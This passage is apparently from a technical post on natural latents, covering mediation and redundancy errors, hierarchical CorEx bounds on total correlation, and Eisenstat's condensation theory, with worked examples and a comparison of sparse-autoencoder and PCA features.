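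The redundancy half of the argument holds for any latent. The mediation half needs Λ to be a function of the observables, because otherwise I(X;Λ) is less than H(Λ). In general,

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − S + H(Λ) − H(Λ|X).

Suppose three observables are noisy copies of a hidden fair coin, each wrong 10% of the time. We can compare the coin with the majority vote of the copies:

| Latent | H(Λ) (bits) | S (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Sum of redundancy errors (bits) |
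|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1.69 | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| Hidden coin | 1 | 1.59 | 0 | 1.41 |

The majority vote has the same entropy as the hidden coin and a higher S, but it is a worse mediator. Given the three copies, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ|X) about the coin is 0.14 bits, so the formula for the total error is too high by that amount for the coin. When one candidate comes from a model rather than from the data, the analyst has to include H(Λ|X) in the ranking.

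Daniel C also suggests replacing a stochastic latent Λ with a deterministic one by searching the functions of X whose entropy equals I(X;Λ) for the one that maximizes S. If this function shares as much information with each observable as Λ does, it has the same mediation error as Λ, and its deterministic redundancy errors equal Λ's stochastic ones. But such a function may not exist. For example, if two flips disagree 11% of the time, the hidden coin behind them has I(X;Λ) = 0.86 bits, but the functions of the two flips with the closest entropies have 0.61 and 0.99 bits.

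### Layers of latents

One latent rarely explains all the dependence among hundreds of observables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, therefore apply CorEx in layers. They take the most probable value of each latent in the first layer and treat these values as the observables for the next. They proved that the contributions of the layers,

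Σ I(Xi;Λ) − Σ I(Λj;X) for the first layer and the equivalent for each later one,

add up to a lower bound on TC(X). Here Λ stands for all the latents in the layer, and Λj for one of them.

They applied this to the monthly returns of 388 large American companies from 1998 to 2013, using layers of 20, 3 and 1 latents with three values each. Many of the groups corresponded to industries. Target, a retailer, had strong links to both a group of department stores and a group of home improvement shops. (This version allows an observable to belong to more than one group.)

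With a lower bound on TC(X), we can reject latents as well as rank them. If held-out data show that ten bike patches have a total correlation of at least 60 bits, the total error of the paint colour is at least 32.5 bits. To show that the error is small, we would need an upper bound on TC(X). Ver Steeg and Galstyan give one for discrete variables, but it adds the uncertainty that remains about every observable once the latents are known, which makes it far too large to be useful for patches of pixels.

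As with joint entropy, a small relative error can be large in bits. One simulation had 400 columns in four groups, where each column was a copy of its group's hidden bit plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 rows, the lower bound came within 1% of the true total correlation after three updates. The hidden bit can be recovered almost perfectly from any column in its group, so the true total correlation is about 396 bits, and 1% of that is about 4 bits.

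### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives each latent a scope, the set of observables it helps to determine. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. To answer a question about some of the observables, we read every latent whose scope includes at least one of them. The conditioned score is the cost of doing this:

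the sum, over the latents we read, of H(latent | all latents with strictly larger scopes).

The score is at least the joint entropy of the observables in the question. If the two are equal for every possible question, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary condensation* gives an example with three words. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two words from that topic. There are three ways to store this information:

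| Question | Each word separately (bits) | Topic shared by all three (bits) | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the version in which all three share the topic is perfect. The others read the topic more than once when answering some questions.

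A more complicated example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. All the clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals. A good condensation has one latent for this shape, and a latent for each group's centre, each cluster's centre, and each point's random position within its cluster. If we instead generate all 36 points from one long list of random numbers, we have to read the whole list to answer a question about a single point.

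The good condensation is not quite perfect, because one point gives only a fairly accurate estimate of its cluster's centre and little information about the clusters' shape. If the three shapes are equally likely, reading the shape can therefore add up to 1.58 unnecessary bits when answering a question about one point, but far fewer when the question is about a whole cluster.

### Converting between condensations and natural latents

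Results published in March 2026 connect these scores to mediation and redundancy. Take any candidate Λ, give it a scope that includes every observable, and store each observable separately as well. For a question about a subset B, the score exceeds the joint entropy by exactly

H(Λ|XB) + TC(XB|Λ).

If the mediation error and each deterministic redundancy error are at most ε, the excess is therefore at most 2ε for every question. When Λ is a function of the observables, the total error used for ranking is also the sum of the excesses for n + 1 questions, one about each observable and one about all of them.

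In the other direction, suppose a condensation has an excess of at most ε for every question. Let Λ contain all the latents whose scopes include at least two observables. Then Λ has a mediation error of at most ε, and any n − 1 observables determine it to within ε bits. Λ is therefore a natural latent under weak redundancy.

For strong redundancy, we can keep only the latent whose scope includes every observable. Each observable determines this latent to within ε bits, but it mediates well only if the latents with intermediate scopes have little entropy once it is known. If they have at most δ bits, the mediation error is at most ε + nδ. In the example of 36 points, the centres of the clusters and groups have intermediate scopes, so no single latent shared by all the points will mediate well.

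### Comparing condensations on real data

As with total error, we can compare two condensations without knowing the joint entropy, because it is the same for both. *Elementary condensation* compares features of language models this way, using 50,000 short passages per dataset to measure how many bits each set of features saves over storing every word separately. For the opening words of children's stories, features from sparse autoencoders saved more bits than those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and both saved more than random directions.

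The order reversed when the shared information was which of 50 words came first. Each of the four autoencoder features in this test detected a single word, so together they carry only about 0.56 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. Four independent features that are each active for 20% of the words could carry up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore depends both on whether the model has represented the shared information and on how well the form of the features suits it. The post does not test Eisenstat's main claim, that any two sufficiently good condensations must contain nearly the same information at each scope. The number of possible scopes doubles with each added observable, so checking all of them is feasible only for small sets.

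Some distributions have no perfect condensation. One is the earlier example of two coin flips and a record of whether they match. In a perfect condensation, each observable would determine any latent it shared with another. Every pair of observables in this example is independent, so a shared latent would have to be constant. The three observables would then have to be stored separately, and answering a question about all of them would take 3 bits, which is more than their joint entropy of 2 bits.

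In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat proposes conditions that can hold even when no single observable reveals a latent. His example has many dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. One sum gives little information about either bias, but enough sums that involve the same die reveal its bias. He expects two condensations that meet these conditions to determine each other's latents approximately, but says the connection between the conditions and the scores is still unclear.
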